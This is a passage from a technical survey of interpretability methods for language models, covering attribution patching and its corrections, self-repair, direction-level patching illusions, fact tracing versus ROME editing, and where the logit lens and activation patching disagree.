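For the enrichment step, they read the subject's state with the logit lens and counted how many of its top 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose through the layers to almost 50%. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". Some of this rise could come from the lens itself, which works poorly on early layers. They ran a better test by disabling ten consecutive sublayers and reading the state at a fixed later layer. Disabling early MLPs lowered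 the share by about 88%, compared with less than 30% for attention.

When knockout stopped the last position from attending to the subject, the share of GPT-2 prompts with an extraction event (described earlier) in an attention sublayer fell from 68.2% to 30.2%. Using the subject's state from an early layer in attention, before enrichment, also made extraction less frequent. Using early states of the other words reduced extraction less, so those words need less processing.

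The enrichment step generalizes least across models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) blocked the outputs of attention and MLP sublayers in newer models. In Qwen-based models, early attention at the subject's last token contributed more to recall than the MLPs did. According to the paper, the earlier test by Meng and colleagues, which froze sublayers at their corrupted values, did not suppress attention enough to reveal this.

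### Attribution patching

Path patching takes even more compute, because the number of pairs of components grows with the square of the number of components. Even without paths, activation patching needs a separate run for each combination of neuron and position. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate in *AtP* that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, has 2.7 billion of these combinations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

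Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once from gradients. Let $M$ be the metric, such as the logit difference, $a$ an activation in the run to be patched, and $a'$ its replacement from the other run. A Taylor expansion around $a$ gives

$$M(a') - M(a) = (a'-a)\cdot\nabla_a M(a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(a'-a)^{\top}H\,(a'-a) + \dots$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Attribution patching keeps only the first term:

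$$\hat\Delta = (a'-a)\cdot\nabla_a M(a)$$

For denoising, $a$ and the gradient come from the corrupted run, and for noising, they come from the clean run. One forward pass on each prompt gives the activations, and a single backward pass gives the gradients for every component. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda gives the example of the largest GPT-2 with a 100-token prompt. Patching each of its 1,200 heads at each position takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes the equivalent of about four forward passes, so it is 30,000 times faster.

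The estimate is good only if the metric changes almost linearly between $a$ and $a'$. Nanda found that it works reasonably well for small changes, such as replacing one head's output, but badly for replacing whole hidden states. Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez (2026), in *Transformer Field Theory*, likewise found that gradients predict patching effects in GPT-2-style models within a limited range where the model behaves linearly.

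Kramár and colleagues identified two situations where attribution patching misses important components. One is a saturated softmax. Suppose a head attends to two positions, and the score of the first is 8 higher than that of the second. The first position then has an attention weight of 0.9997. A patch that changes the gap from 8 to −2 lowers this weight to 0.12, a change of −0.88. But the slope of the softmax at 8 is only 0.00034, so the linear estimate of the change is −0.0034, about 260 times too small.

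The other problem is cancellation between a component's direct and indirect effects. A component might raise the metric by 1.00 directly and lower it by 0.90 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.10. If the linear approximation overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is only 0.01, and the component looks unimportant.

### Repairs

The method Kramár and colleagues propose, AtP\*, has a separate repair for each failure. For queries and keys, it calculates the attention weights exactly after the patch and uses the gradient only from there on:

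$$\hat\Delta = \sum_j \big(a'_{ij} - a_{ij}\big)\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial a_{ij}}$$

In the example above, this uses the true change of −0.88. Doing so for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes. To reduce cancellation, AtP\* repeats the backward pass once per layer, setting that layer's gradient to zero each time, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. If the indirect effect runs through the zeroed layer, it can no longer cancel the direct effect.

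Kramár and colleagues recommend using the estimates to decide which components to patch exactly. Exact patching then exposes any overestimates, but an underestimated component may never be tested. They compared how many passes different methods needed to find the components with the largest true effects in Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters. Plain attribution patching beat the alternatives, which included patching random groups of components, and AtP\* missed fewer components. In their attention example, most of the improvement came from the repair for queries and keys. The repair for cancellation mattered less when they averaged over many prompts, because cancellation often varies by prompt.

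Later work suggests these repairs fix only part of the problem. *When Attribution Patching Lies* traces most of the error to the response of the whole network above the patch. The curvature of that response was 2 to 66 times that of the patched component alone, and the two were almost uncorrelated. The paper therefore adds the second-order term of the Taylor expansion, which needs an extra backward pass for each component. It measures the error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In Llama 3.1 8B, the error on the indirect-object task fell from 19.8% to 8.4%, and to 3.5% when the correction moved from $a$ to $a'$ in five steps. On factual recall, it fell only from 53.2% to 48.7%, even with five steps. In Pythia 410M, the one-step correction overshot and doubled the error on the indirect-object task.

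Integrated gradients avoid relying on the slope at one end by averaging the gradient along the straight line from $a$ to $a'$:

$$M(a') - M(a) = (a'-a)\cdot\int_0^1 \nabla_a M\big(a + t(a'-a)\big)\,dt$$

This equation is exact, so the only error comes from approximating the integral with a few points. In the softmax example, five evenly spaced points give an estimate of −0.89, close to the true −0.88. But each component has its own line, so each needs its own backward passes. *When Attribution Patching Lies* estimates that this takes about 25 days on one GPU per task for models of 8 billion parameters or more. A faster variant moves the embeddings of the whole prompt from one input to the other in steps and uses the gradients at each step for every component. This needs only a handful of passes, but the activations don't follow the line in the equation, so the result isn't exact even with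 many steps.

### How the methods compare

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, tested how well each method finds circuits. A method scores the connections between components, called edges, and the benchmark keeps the highest-scoring ones and patches corrupted activations into the rest. With $m$ for the logit difference, $C$ for the circuit, $N$ for the full model and $\varnothing$ for the model with everything patched, the faithfulness of a circuit is

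$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

This has the same form as recovery. Mueller and colleagues calculate it for ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and report the average distance from 1, so lower is better. The table gives some of their results, with a dash where the method needed too much compute to run.

| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 small | Indirect object, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Indirect object, Llama 3.1 8B | Multiple choice, Llama 3.1 8B | Easy science questions, Llama 3.1 8B |
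|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of edges | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | – |
| Attribution patching of edges | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Integrated gradients, moving the inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Integrated gradients, moving the activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.69 |

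Integrated gradients with moving inputs did best on average across all tasks and models, but plain attribution patching of edges was often just as good and sometimes better. Scoring whole components instead of edges did much worse, probably because keeping a component means keeping all its outgoing edges, which makes the circuit larger.

The poor result for exact patching on Qwen is surprising, since the other methods are supposed to approximate it. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for it because it is so slow, which may explain part of the gap. Exact patching also tests each edge with all others intact, whereas the benchmark patches many edges at once. If two edges can replace each other, patching either one alone has little effect, so both look unimportant, but a circuit without both will fail. Jointly learning which edges to keep should avoid this problem, but the one method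 in the comparison that does so did not score highest either.

A method can therefore estimate single patches well but choose circuits badly, or the reverse. For example, *When Attribution Patching Lies* found that GIM, a method designed to find faithful circuits, gave worse estimates for individual heads than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. Relevance patching, which replaces gradients with other rules for passing importance backwards, can also be used to find circuits. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) used it in two of the benchmark's best methods and found that it worked well for edges in Llama 3.1.

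In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that on a given prompt, attribution patching tends to err in the same direction for many neurons. Their method, Guided-AP, patches a small sample of neurons exactly, takes the median error, and adds it to the estimates for the unpatched neurons. It uses its remaining exact patches on the neurons with the largest estimates. In Gemma 2 9B, with 256 exact patches for each layer of 14,336 neurons, its average error was 17% to 26% lower than when all the computing time was used to patch the neurons with the largest estimates. In Qwen3-32B it was 14% to 18% lower. In Gemma, however, both approaches identified the ten most important neurons almost perfectly, so the correction matters mainly to researchers who need the sizes of the smaller effects.

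The sample has to be representative, because the correction made the results worse in eight of nine settings when the median error came from the neurons with the largest estimates. A second version of Guided-AP learns each attention head's typical error from earlier prompts and uses it to correct the head's average effect on new ones. On factual recall, this cut the error by 75% to 79% in two Qwen models. But on the indirect-object task, it raised the error by 52% in Qwen2.5-7B, probably because the method had measured each head mainly on prompts where the head's estimated effect was large.

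## What a patching effect does and does not show about location

An exact patch with a sensible metric shows what depends on one activation in one pair of runs, which is not enough to establish a location. For example, suppose a model answers "Rome" using only two components, A and B. In one version of the model, either component is enough to produce the answer, while in the other, the model needs both.

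| Patch | Either part is enough | Both parts are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Noise A | still "Rome" | "Rome" is lost |
| Noise A and B | "Rome" is lost | "Rome" is lost |
| Denoise A | "Rome" returns | still "Paris" |
| Denoise A and B | "Rome" returns | "Rome" returns |

In Heimersheim and Nanda's comparison, backup heads that do the same job in parallel behave like an OR gate, and a head that relies on an earlier head behaves like an AND gate.

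If noising a component breaks the behaviour, the behaviour depends on that component's clean activation when everything else is clean. If denoising the component restores the behaviour, its clean activation is sufficient for the behaviour when the input is corrupted. A null result in one test does not determine the result of the other.

Patching shows necessity and sufficiency only for the chosen pair of prompts. In the model that needs both parts, A and B, a corrupted prompt that changes only A's input makes A look both necessary and sufficient. B has the same activation in both runs, so patching it doesn't change the output.

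Whether a component looks necessary or sufficient also depends on the metric. Suppose A and B each add 3 logits to the lead of "Rome" over "Paris", and the lead is +4 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run. Patching one component in either direction gives +1, so the model answers "Rome" and each component looks sufficient but unnecessary. If the clean and corrupted leads are +2 and −4 instead, the same patches give −1, and each component looks necessary but insufficient. The components do the same thing in both cases, and the logit difference attributes half the gap to each. A metric that records only the top answer would make them look like an OR gate in the first case and an AND gate in the second.

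### Self-repair

Later components often make up for part of what a patch removes. The backup name movers in the indirect-object circuit do this when the usual name movers are disabled. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in factual recall, using a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. They measured each sublayer's importance at the last position both by its direct logit attribution for the model's top token and by how much that token's logit fell when they replaced the sublayer's output with its output on other prompts.

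For most prompts and layers, the fall from removing a sublayer was smaller than the sublayer's direct contribution. One would expect it to be at least as large, since the removal also takes away input that later layers use. Outside the late layers, the two measures hardly correlated.

To find out why, McGrath and colleagues recalculated the direct contributions after each replacement. When they replaced the output of attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed much more than before, while the other attention layers' contributions barely changed. Some later MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the top token, lowered it less. Heimersheim and Nanda estimate that these changes compensated for only about 70% of the lost contribution. Dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network, did not cause this compensation, because the developers trained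 this model without it.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single heads on ordinary text. They replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text and defined

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the logit of the correct next token and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct contribution to it. If a head contributes 0.5 logits and removing it costs only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

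Many heads in the later layers of Pythia-1B showed self-repair over a million tokens of its training data, and so did heads in other model families. But the amount varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. It ranged from almost none to more than the head's original contribution, in which case removing the head improved the prediction. Researchers therefore can't correct a noising result by multiplying it by a fixed factor.

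Some self-repair involves no later head or MLP at all. Rushing and Nanda estimate that perhaps 30% comes from the final normalisation. If $S$ is its divisor before the patch and $S'$ the divisor after it, then for a head whose output goes straight to the final state,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Removing a head usually shortens the residual vector, so the divisor shrinks and every remaining contribution grows. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5, and the ratio of the old divisor to the new one, $S/S'$, is 1.02. Rescaling adds 0.3 to the logit and removing the head's contribution subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. Rescaling affects the logit difference less. If the correct token leads by 4 logits, rescaling adds only 0.08 to that lead.

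The choice of replacement matters as well. Rushing and Nanda looked at the 2% of tokens where one head in Pythia-160M contributed most. The divisor shrank on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, on 99% when they used its average output, and on all of them when they used zeros.

They traced another part of self-repair to a few MLP neurons, which vary by prompt and normally cancel some of what earlier components write. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that apparent repair reflects opposition that already exists in the clean run. On the indirect-object task, all seven heads that fitted its model were already providing this opposition, rather than switching on after the ablation. If this is common, denoising has a similar problem, because restoring a component would also bring back the opposition to it.

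A small noising effect can therefore mean that a component does little or that others compensate for its loss. Researchers can check which by also measuring the component's direct contribution, or by holding later components at their clean outputs during the patch. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for backup heads by removing the main heads and measuring how much more each remaining head then matters. It compares these scores with how much each head repaired, measured by freezing the head while the main heads were missing. The correlation was positive in 11 of 12 tests across four kinds of head. The scores are therefore useful for choosing candidates, but they may not identify every backup.

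### Patching a single direction

Self-repair can hide a component that matters. A patch can also succeed at a place the model doesn't normally use, and this is a particular risk when researchers patch only one direction of an activation. They do so because models often encode a feature as a direction spread over many neurons. If $v$ is a vector of length one, patching from run A into run B along $v$ gives

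$$h_B \leftarrow h_B + (v\cdot h_A - v\cdot h_B)\,v$$

and leaves everything perpendicular to $v$ unchanged. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds $v$ by gradient descent, adjusting it until the patch changes the output in the intended way.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, use a network with three hidden units to show what can go wrong with patching. For an input $x$, the units are $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the network returns $x$. The first unit has no effect on the output, and the second could affect it but is always zero, so only the third carries the input to the output.

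Suppose we patch from a run with $x = 5$ into a run with $x = 1$, along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching the third unit would also give 5, but this patch does not change that unit. Instead, it uses the difference between the inputs in the first unit, which the output ignores, to activate the second unit, which is normally inactive. Makelov and colleagues call the second unit a dormant pathway and the result an interpretability illusion.

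This can easily happen in MLPs. In GPT-2 small, each MLP's second matrix turns 3,072 neuron activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activations have no effect on the MLP's output. Makelov and colleagues tested the indirect-object circuit's position signal, which controls which name the name movers avoid. They used DAS to find one direction for the signal in the layer-8 MLP, which has no known role in the circuit, and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They patched between prompts with the two names in opposite orders. In the table, a 100% drop would mean that the right name's average lead in logits was eliminated. The readable part of a direction is what remains after removing everything that has no effect on the MLP's output or, for the residual stream, on the name movers' queries.

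| What they patched | MLP: drop in logit difference | MLP: answers changed | Residual stream: drop in logit difference | Residual stream: answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 0% | 124% | 55% |
| DAS direction | 47% | 4% | 141% | 75% |
| Readable part only | 14% | 0.2% | 128% | 63% |

Patching the whole MLP activation slightly helped the right answer, but patching one direction within it removed almost half of that answer's lead. Most of this effect disappeared after removing the part of the direction that downstream weights cannot read, while the same removal changed little for a direction in the residual stream. An MLP with random weights also contained a direction, and its effect was stronger than that of the one in the real MLP. The effect therefore seems to depend on where the MLP sits in the network, not on what it has learned. Makelov and colleagues expect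 to find such directions in most MLPs that lie between two communicating components. They recommend searching the residual stream instead, because every update at a position has to pass through it.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. In their view, finding a direction that changes only 4% of answers amounts to finding nothing, and they say their own studies routinely score much higher, around 85% in one case. They also object to measuring the drop in logit difference as a percentage. If a model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and the other name 0.495, a patch that lowers the first to 0.5025 counts as a drop of about 50%.

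The warning about the metric is fair but does not apply to this experiment. The average lead was about 3.5 logits, or odds of 33 to 1, and reducing that lead by 47% leaves odds of about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues add that several components in this circuit share the task, so one that accounts for half the lead would look important.

Wu and colleagues also argue that the test can reject a genuine direction. In the three-unit network, the readable part of the third unit's direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with that vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the true route appears to be mostly illusory. But this result depends on keeping the vector's reduced length. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length one, which brings the output back to 5. Wu and colleagues state, however, that rescaling would strengthen their objection. The illusory direction also gives 5 after rescaling,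 so the test can't separate the two directions in this network, because a single output number allows only one readable direction. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where an MLP writes 768 numbers.

A stronger objection applies to a second experiment, on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, because Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. With so little data, DAS unsurprisingly finds a direction that turns one answer into the other, and that direction probably would not work for other facts. They tested the indirect-object directions on new names and sentence templates, so the objection doesn't apply to those.

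The two groups largely agree on the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, the direction they found changed 70% of answers when patched in the residual stream and 4% when patched in the MLP. Their results also show how a sweep over single components can miss a distributed signal. Patching the output of the whole layer-8 attention sublayer changed 48% of answers, but patching any single head changed about 0%. Patching the two heads that earlier work had identified as carrying the signal changed less than 20% of answers, even when both were patched together.

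Makelov and colleagues and Wu and colleagues disagree about what the MLP result means. Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP could contain two meaningful directions whose effects normally cancel, and that the patch might separate them. They think this unlikely, partly because it would have to be true of so many MLPs, but admit that the field has no agreed definition of a true explanation. Wu and colleagues regard such directions as facts about how the network represents information. Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the later conference version of the original paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024).

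### Tracing a fact and editing it

If patching located a stored fact, it should help to decide which weights to change. Hase and colleagues tested this on the 652 facts in GPT-J mentioned earlier. Their main editing method was ROME, which Meng and colleagues had introduced together with causal tracing. It makes a small change to the second matrix of one MLP so that the model gives a new, false answer. The rewrite score measures how much of the possible increase in that answer's probability the edit achieves:

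$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6, its default, and over 96% at every other layer tested except the last. For many facts, however, the causal tracing effect peaked outside layers 4 to 9, the usual range for such edits, with some peaking in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20. At layer 6, stronger tracing effects were associated with slightly less successful edits (correlation −0.13), and at most layers the correlation was close to zero. On its own, the tracing effect explained 1.6% of the variance in rewrite scores.

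The scores were so close to the maximum that tracing had little variation to predict. The poor results at the last layer probably accounted for much of the variance explained by the choice of layer. Hase and colleagues' further experiments left more room for scores to vary. They tried erasing a fact, strengthening it, and making the model answer as it does when noise hides the subject. They also designed a task to resemble causal tracing as closely as possible, in which the edit has to make the model give the true answer despite the noise.

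Across all these tasks and four editing methods, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The relationship was clearest in the task designed to resemble tracing, but even there, ignoring the tracing result and editing an early-to-middle layer worked better.

Hase and colleagues think causal tracing shows where hidden states carry a fact during a run, but not where a change to the weights would work best. Many layers could store a fact, and an edit to one layer may override what several others contribute. They don't conclude that tracing is wrong, and they credit it with showing the importance of the subject's last token, which is on average the best position for ROME to target.

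Makelov and colleagues propose a mechanism for this mismatch. ROME changes the matrix from $W$ to $W + ab^{\top}$, which adds $(b\cdot x)\,a$ to the MLP's output for every activation $x$. An intervention along one direction of the activations also adds a multiple of a fixed vector to the output. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, they found interventions of this kind that closely matched ROME's edits. When they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's second matrix ignores, all rewrite scores fell below 0.001. ROME may therefore work by activating a dormant pathway, which would require the MLP to be able to write to the right place but not to store the fact.

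An example in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* by Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) is consistent with this. They used ROME at layer 17 of GPT-2 XL to change the completion of "Elon Musk was born in" from South Africa to Germany. The logit lens first showed "South" as the top token at layer 42 in the original model, but showed "Germany" at layer 24 in the edited model. The edit worked, but the model doesn't seem to reach the new answer the way it reached the old one.

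Benz and colleagues also found that rewording a prompt can change which layer causal tracing identifies. For the location of the Eiffel Tower, it identified layer 16 with "is in the middle of", layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 with "remains the most iconic structure in". Two wordings for the Space Needle gave layers 18 and 14.

These are a few examples in an old model, and Benz and colleagues say the question needs more thorough study. The peaks tended to fall in the same broad region, so the examples don't undermine the finding that middle layers matter on average. But someone who traces a single prompt and edits the layer with the highest peak could choose a different layer after rephrasing the prompt. Tracing several paraphrases would at least show how much the peak moves.

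### Where a signal converges and which weights produce it

The weight patching experiments described earlier suggest that activation patching favours components that collect a signal over those whose weights produce it. For each instruction, Sun and colleagues first averaged the difference between the instruction-trained model's hidden states with and without the instruction, at a chosen layer. This gave a direction that represents "follow the instruction". They scored each component $c$ by how far its trained weights moved the base model towards that direction:

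$$E_w(c) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{F(\text{base with } c\text{'s trained weights}) - F(\text{base})}{F(\text{trained}) - F(\text{base})}\right]$$

Here $F$ is the similarity between the model's hidden state and the direction. The score has the same form as recovery, but with weights in place of activations. For comparison, they copied the component's activation from the trained model and left the base model's weights unchanged.

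The instruction studied most closely, using Llama 3.2 3B, was to write in capital letters. Few components ranked high under both activation patching and weight patching. Removing a few of the top activation-patching heads sharply reduced performance, but restoring only those heads recovered little of it. The model therefore needs these heads, but they can't create the signal by themselves. Removing the early neurons identified by weight patching did more damage, and restoring them recovered much more.

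If the heads collect a signal that the neurons produce, tracing back from the heads should lead to the same neurons. Sun and colleagues traced back from the top 20 heads on six instructions. The neurons they reached overlapped with those found by weight patching by an average of 35% in the 3B model, 34% in an 8B model and 37% in a 13B model. Both rankings use the differences between the two models' weights, so one would expect some overlap anyway.

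Single-component scores can also mislead in weight patching. No single neuron accounted for the behaviour, but performance collapsed once Sun and colleagues had removed enough of the early neurons. Scoring every neuron in the 13B model by exact weight patching took about 20 days on three GPUs, so they used a gradient approximation to select candidates. The two methods shared 80% of their top 1,000 neurons in the 3B model but only 49% in the 13B model.

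### Several explanations for the same results

Even a complete set of patching results may fit more than one account of the computation. Wu and colleagues give the example of a network that computes $x - x + x$. The output equals $x$, but either positive term could be the one that carries it, while the other cancels with $-x$. The three-unit network has the same ambiguity, because a suitable rotation of its hidden coordinates makes the supposedly illusory direction the ordinary route from input to output. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that such a rotation in a transformer would mix the activations of different components, such as an MLP and the residual stream. They prefer explanations that keep components separate, because heads and MLPs seem to do different kinds of work.

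Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for this ambiguity in networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. They trained multilayer perceptrons on Boolean functions and found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. When they started from candidate algorithms and searched for each in the network, more than one fitted, and the same algorithm could fit in more than one place. So finding one circuit that passes all the tests does not show that it is the only one. It is unclear how common this ambiguity is in language models, where nobody can check every candidate.

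The problem gets worse if researchers can choose freely how to translate between hidden states and the variables of an algorithm. DAS uses a linear map, but causal abstraction, the theory behind interchange interventions, does not require one. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, sufficiently flexible maps can match any network to any algorithm. They also trained such maps on language models with random weights, which cannot do the indirect-object task. Interventions using these maps still produced the algorithm's predicted answer 100% of the time.

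When an interchange intervention uses a trained map to find a variable in the activations, the result is evidence about the model only if the map is restricted. The usual restriction is to linear maps, which assumes that the model encodes the variable linearly. Ordinary activation patching avoids this problem because it copies activations without a trained map, but it can locate information only to a whole component or hidden state.

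## When the logit lens and patching disagree

The logit lens and activation patching can lead to opposite conclusions about the same hidden state because the lens depends only on the directions that the unembedding uses, while the effect of a patch depends on what later layers do with the whole vector.

### A state with three coordinates

Suppose the state at "in" has three coordinates. If we leave out normalisation, the unembedding takes the first two as the logits of "Rome" and "Paris" and does not use the third. The state starts at (0, 0, 0). Layer 1 writes +1 in the third coordinate if the prompt names the Colosseum and −1 if it names the Louvre. Layer 2 adds twice the third coordinate to the first and subtracts the same amount from the second.

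| Run | State after layer 1 | Lens probability of "Rome" after layer 1 | State after layer 2 | Final logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colosseum | (0, 0, 1) | 0.5 | (2, −2, 1) | 4 |
| Louvre | (0, 0, −1) | 0.5 | (−2, 2, −1) | −4 |
| Louvre, with the layer-1 state from the Colosseum run | (0, 0, 1) | 0.5 | (2, −2, 1) | 4 |

After layer 1, the logit lens gives an even split for both landmarks, but patching the state there moves the logit difference from −4 to +4, a recovery of 1. A tuned lens could learn to output "Rome" after layer 1, but only by performing layer 2's computation itself.

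The third coordinate might encode the city, or it might encode only which landmark the prompt names, in which case layer 2 recalls the city. The patch can't distinguish these possibilities, since both would give the same numbers for this pair of prompts. Patching the same state into a prompt about the landmark's age could help, because a state that encodes only the city should not change the answer to that prompt.

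The opposite disagreement can occur when one layer writes a word and a later layer erases it. We can add a fourth coordinate to the example, which the unembedding uses as the logit of "arena". Layer 1 writes 3 there for the Colosseum and 0 for the Louvre, and layer 2 subtracts the coordinate's value. After layer 1 of the Colosseum run, the lens gives "arena" a probability of 91%. But patching this coordinate from either run into the other has no effect on the output, because layer 2 resets it to zero.

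This works only if we patch the fourth coordinate alone. Patching the whole state would also move the third coordinate and change the answer. Someone who saw "arena" in the lens and a recovery of 1 at the same layer might then conclude that "arena" leads the model to "Rome", although the two results come from different coordinates.

The null result also depends on how layer 2 erases the word. If layer 2 subtracted a fixed 3 whenever the prompt named the Colosseum, replacing the original 3 with 0 would leave −3. The patch would then lower the final logit of "arena", even though the word has no net effect in a normal run.

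| Lens at a state | Patching the state | What this supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the answer | Changes the output | The answer is readable, and the output depends on the state | Whether the output depends on the readable part |
| Does not show the answer | Changes the output | The output depends on something that the unembedding does not read as the answer | Whether that is the answer in other directions, an earlier step or an instruction |
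| Shows the answer | No change | The answer is readable, but the output does not depend on this copy of it | Whether a later layer erases it, both runs contain it, or other components compensate (self-repair) |
| Does not show the answer | No change | Neither method gives evidence that the answer is there | Whether it is at another position or spread over several states |

### Multiple-choice answers

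In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) used both methods to study how models answer multiple-choice questions. A typical prompt reads "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?", followed by four colours labelled A to D. For patching, they moved the right colour to a different place in the list, which changed the correct letter, for example from A to B. They then copied the last token's state from one version of the prompt into the other.

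They looked most closely at Olmo 7B Instruct, a 32-layer model from 2024. On the colour questions, patching changed the predicted letter only at layer 24 or later. The effect came from a single head in layer 24's attention sublayer, but the lens did not yet show the letter there. The projected logit of the right letter rose mainly at layers 26 and 29. The MLP outputs raised the logits of all four letters about equally, and attention at layers 26, 27 and 29 put the right letter ahead of the others.

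Another patch suggests what the state at layer 24 contains. Wiegreffe and colleagues kept the right option in the same position but changed the labels from letters to the numbers 1 to 4. Patching then had its decisive effect at layer 29. They suggest that layer 24 encodes the right option's position and layer 29 encodes its symbol. If so, the state at layer 24 is like the third coordinate in the example. It determines the answer, but it encodes a position, such as "the second option", rather than a word the model is about to output. In the 2026 experiments described earlier, Thavarasa and Sukumar found a similar order in newer models, which encoded the truth of a condition before the answer word.

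With unusual labels such as Q, Z, R and X, the lens showed something closer to the "arena" case. It first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which were not in the prompt, then switched abruptly to the right symbols at layer 29. Patching also strongly promoted the new symbol only from layer 29 on. The early "A" may be a by-product, since a direction that means "first option" could easily overlap with the unembedding of "A", or it may be a real intermediate step. Patching whole states can't distinguish these explanations. With the labels 1 to 4, however, the letters' probabilities stayed negligible, so the model does not always need an intermediate "A" that the lens can read.

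### Function vectors

A hidden state can also carry an instruction, such as "name the capital", which researchers extract as a function vector. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) ran models on 15 inputs, each with and without worked examples of a task. The function vector is the average difference between the last token's states in the two conditions. Adding a multiple of it to the state in a new prompt without examples should make the model perform the task.

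Nadaf tested 12 tasks, including antonyms, past tenses, capitals and first letters, with eight prompt wordings each. The models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B v0.3. Steering counted as successful if its average accuracy was above 10%, and the lens if the answer's first token was among its top ten in more than 10% of examples at some layer. Both succeeded in 58 of the 72 combinations of task and model, only steering in 10, only the lens in 3, and neither in 1.

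Some gaps were very large. For capitals in the base Llama model, adding the vector at layer 4 with the best wording produced the right answer 88.0% of the time, while the lens peaked at 5.6%. For first letters in the instruction-tuned Llama, the figures were 96.0% and 4.7%.

These figures exaggerate the disagreement, because the lens accuracies come from runs without the vector. The base Llama named the right capital in only 8% of those runs, so there was little for the lens to find. When Nadaf applied the lens after adding the vector, its accuracy rose from 1.2% to 91.8% for object colours in the instruction-tuned Mistral, one of the ten combinations where only steering had succeeded. In that case, the two methods agree when applied to the same run.

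For capitals in the base Llama, lens accuracy after steering still reached only 7.8%. Much of the gap between lens and steering accuracy could come from the scoring, however. The lens is scored on the first token of the answer, while steering counts as correct if the answer appears anywhere in the first five tokens. If the 7.8% covers the last layer, where the lens shows the model's actual output, then either the model usually doesn't give the capital as its next token, or the lens score misses the spelling it uses.

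Nadaf also projected the function vectors themselves onto the vocabulary and got mostly meaningless fragments, even for vectors that steered with over 90% accuracy. One would expect this from a vector that acts as an instruction, since the same vector makes the model answer "Paris" for France and "Tokyo" for Japan and so can't contain either answer. The result is good evidence that a vector can reliably change the output even when the logit lens can't decode it into meaningful tokens.

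Nadaf repeated the comparison with a form of tuned lens to check whether drift explained the gaps. Of the 14 gaps listed for this check (the main analysis has 10), 13 remained. But this lens was much weaker than Belrose and colleagues' version. It could only rescale and shift each coordinate separately, and it was trained to minimise the squared distance to the final state instead of matching the output distribution. In the three-coordinate model, such a lens would still give the same prediction for the Colosseum and the Louvre, because it can't move anything from the third coordinate into the first two. The check therefore does not rule out that the answer was present in rotated directions.

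A more flexible probe, a small neural network, recovered the answer in five of the ten main cases. For first letters in the instruction-tuned Gemma, the right answer was in its top ten for 91.2% of examples with words it had not seen in training, compared with 34.6% for a control probe trained on shuffled labels. For object colours it scored between 82% and 88% in every model, but the control did at least as well, because there are so few colours that a probe can do well by guessing the common ones.

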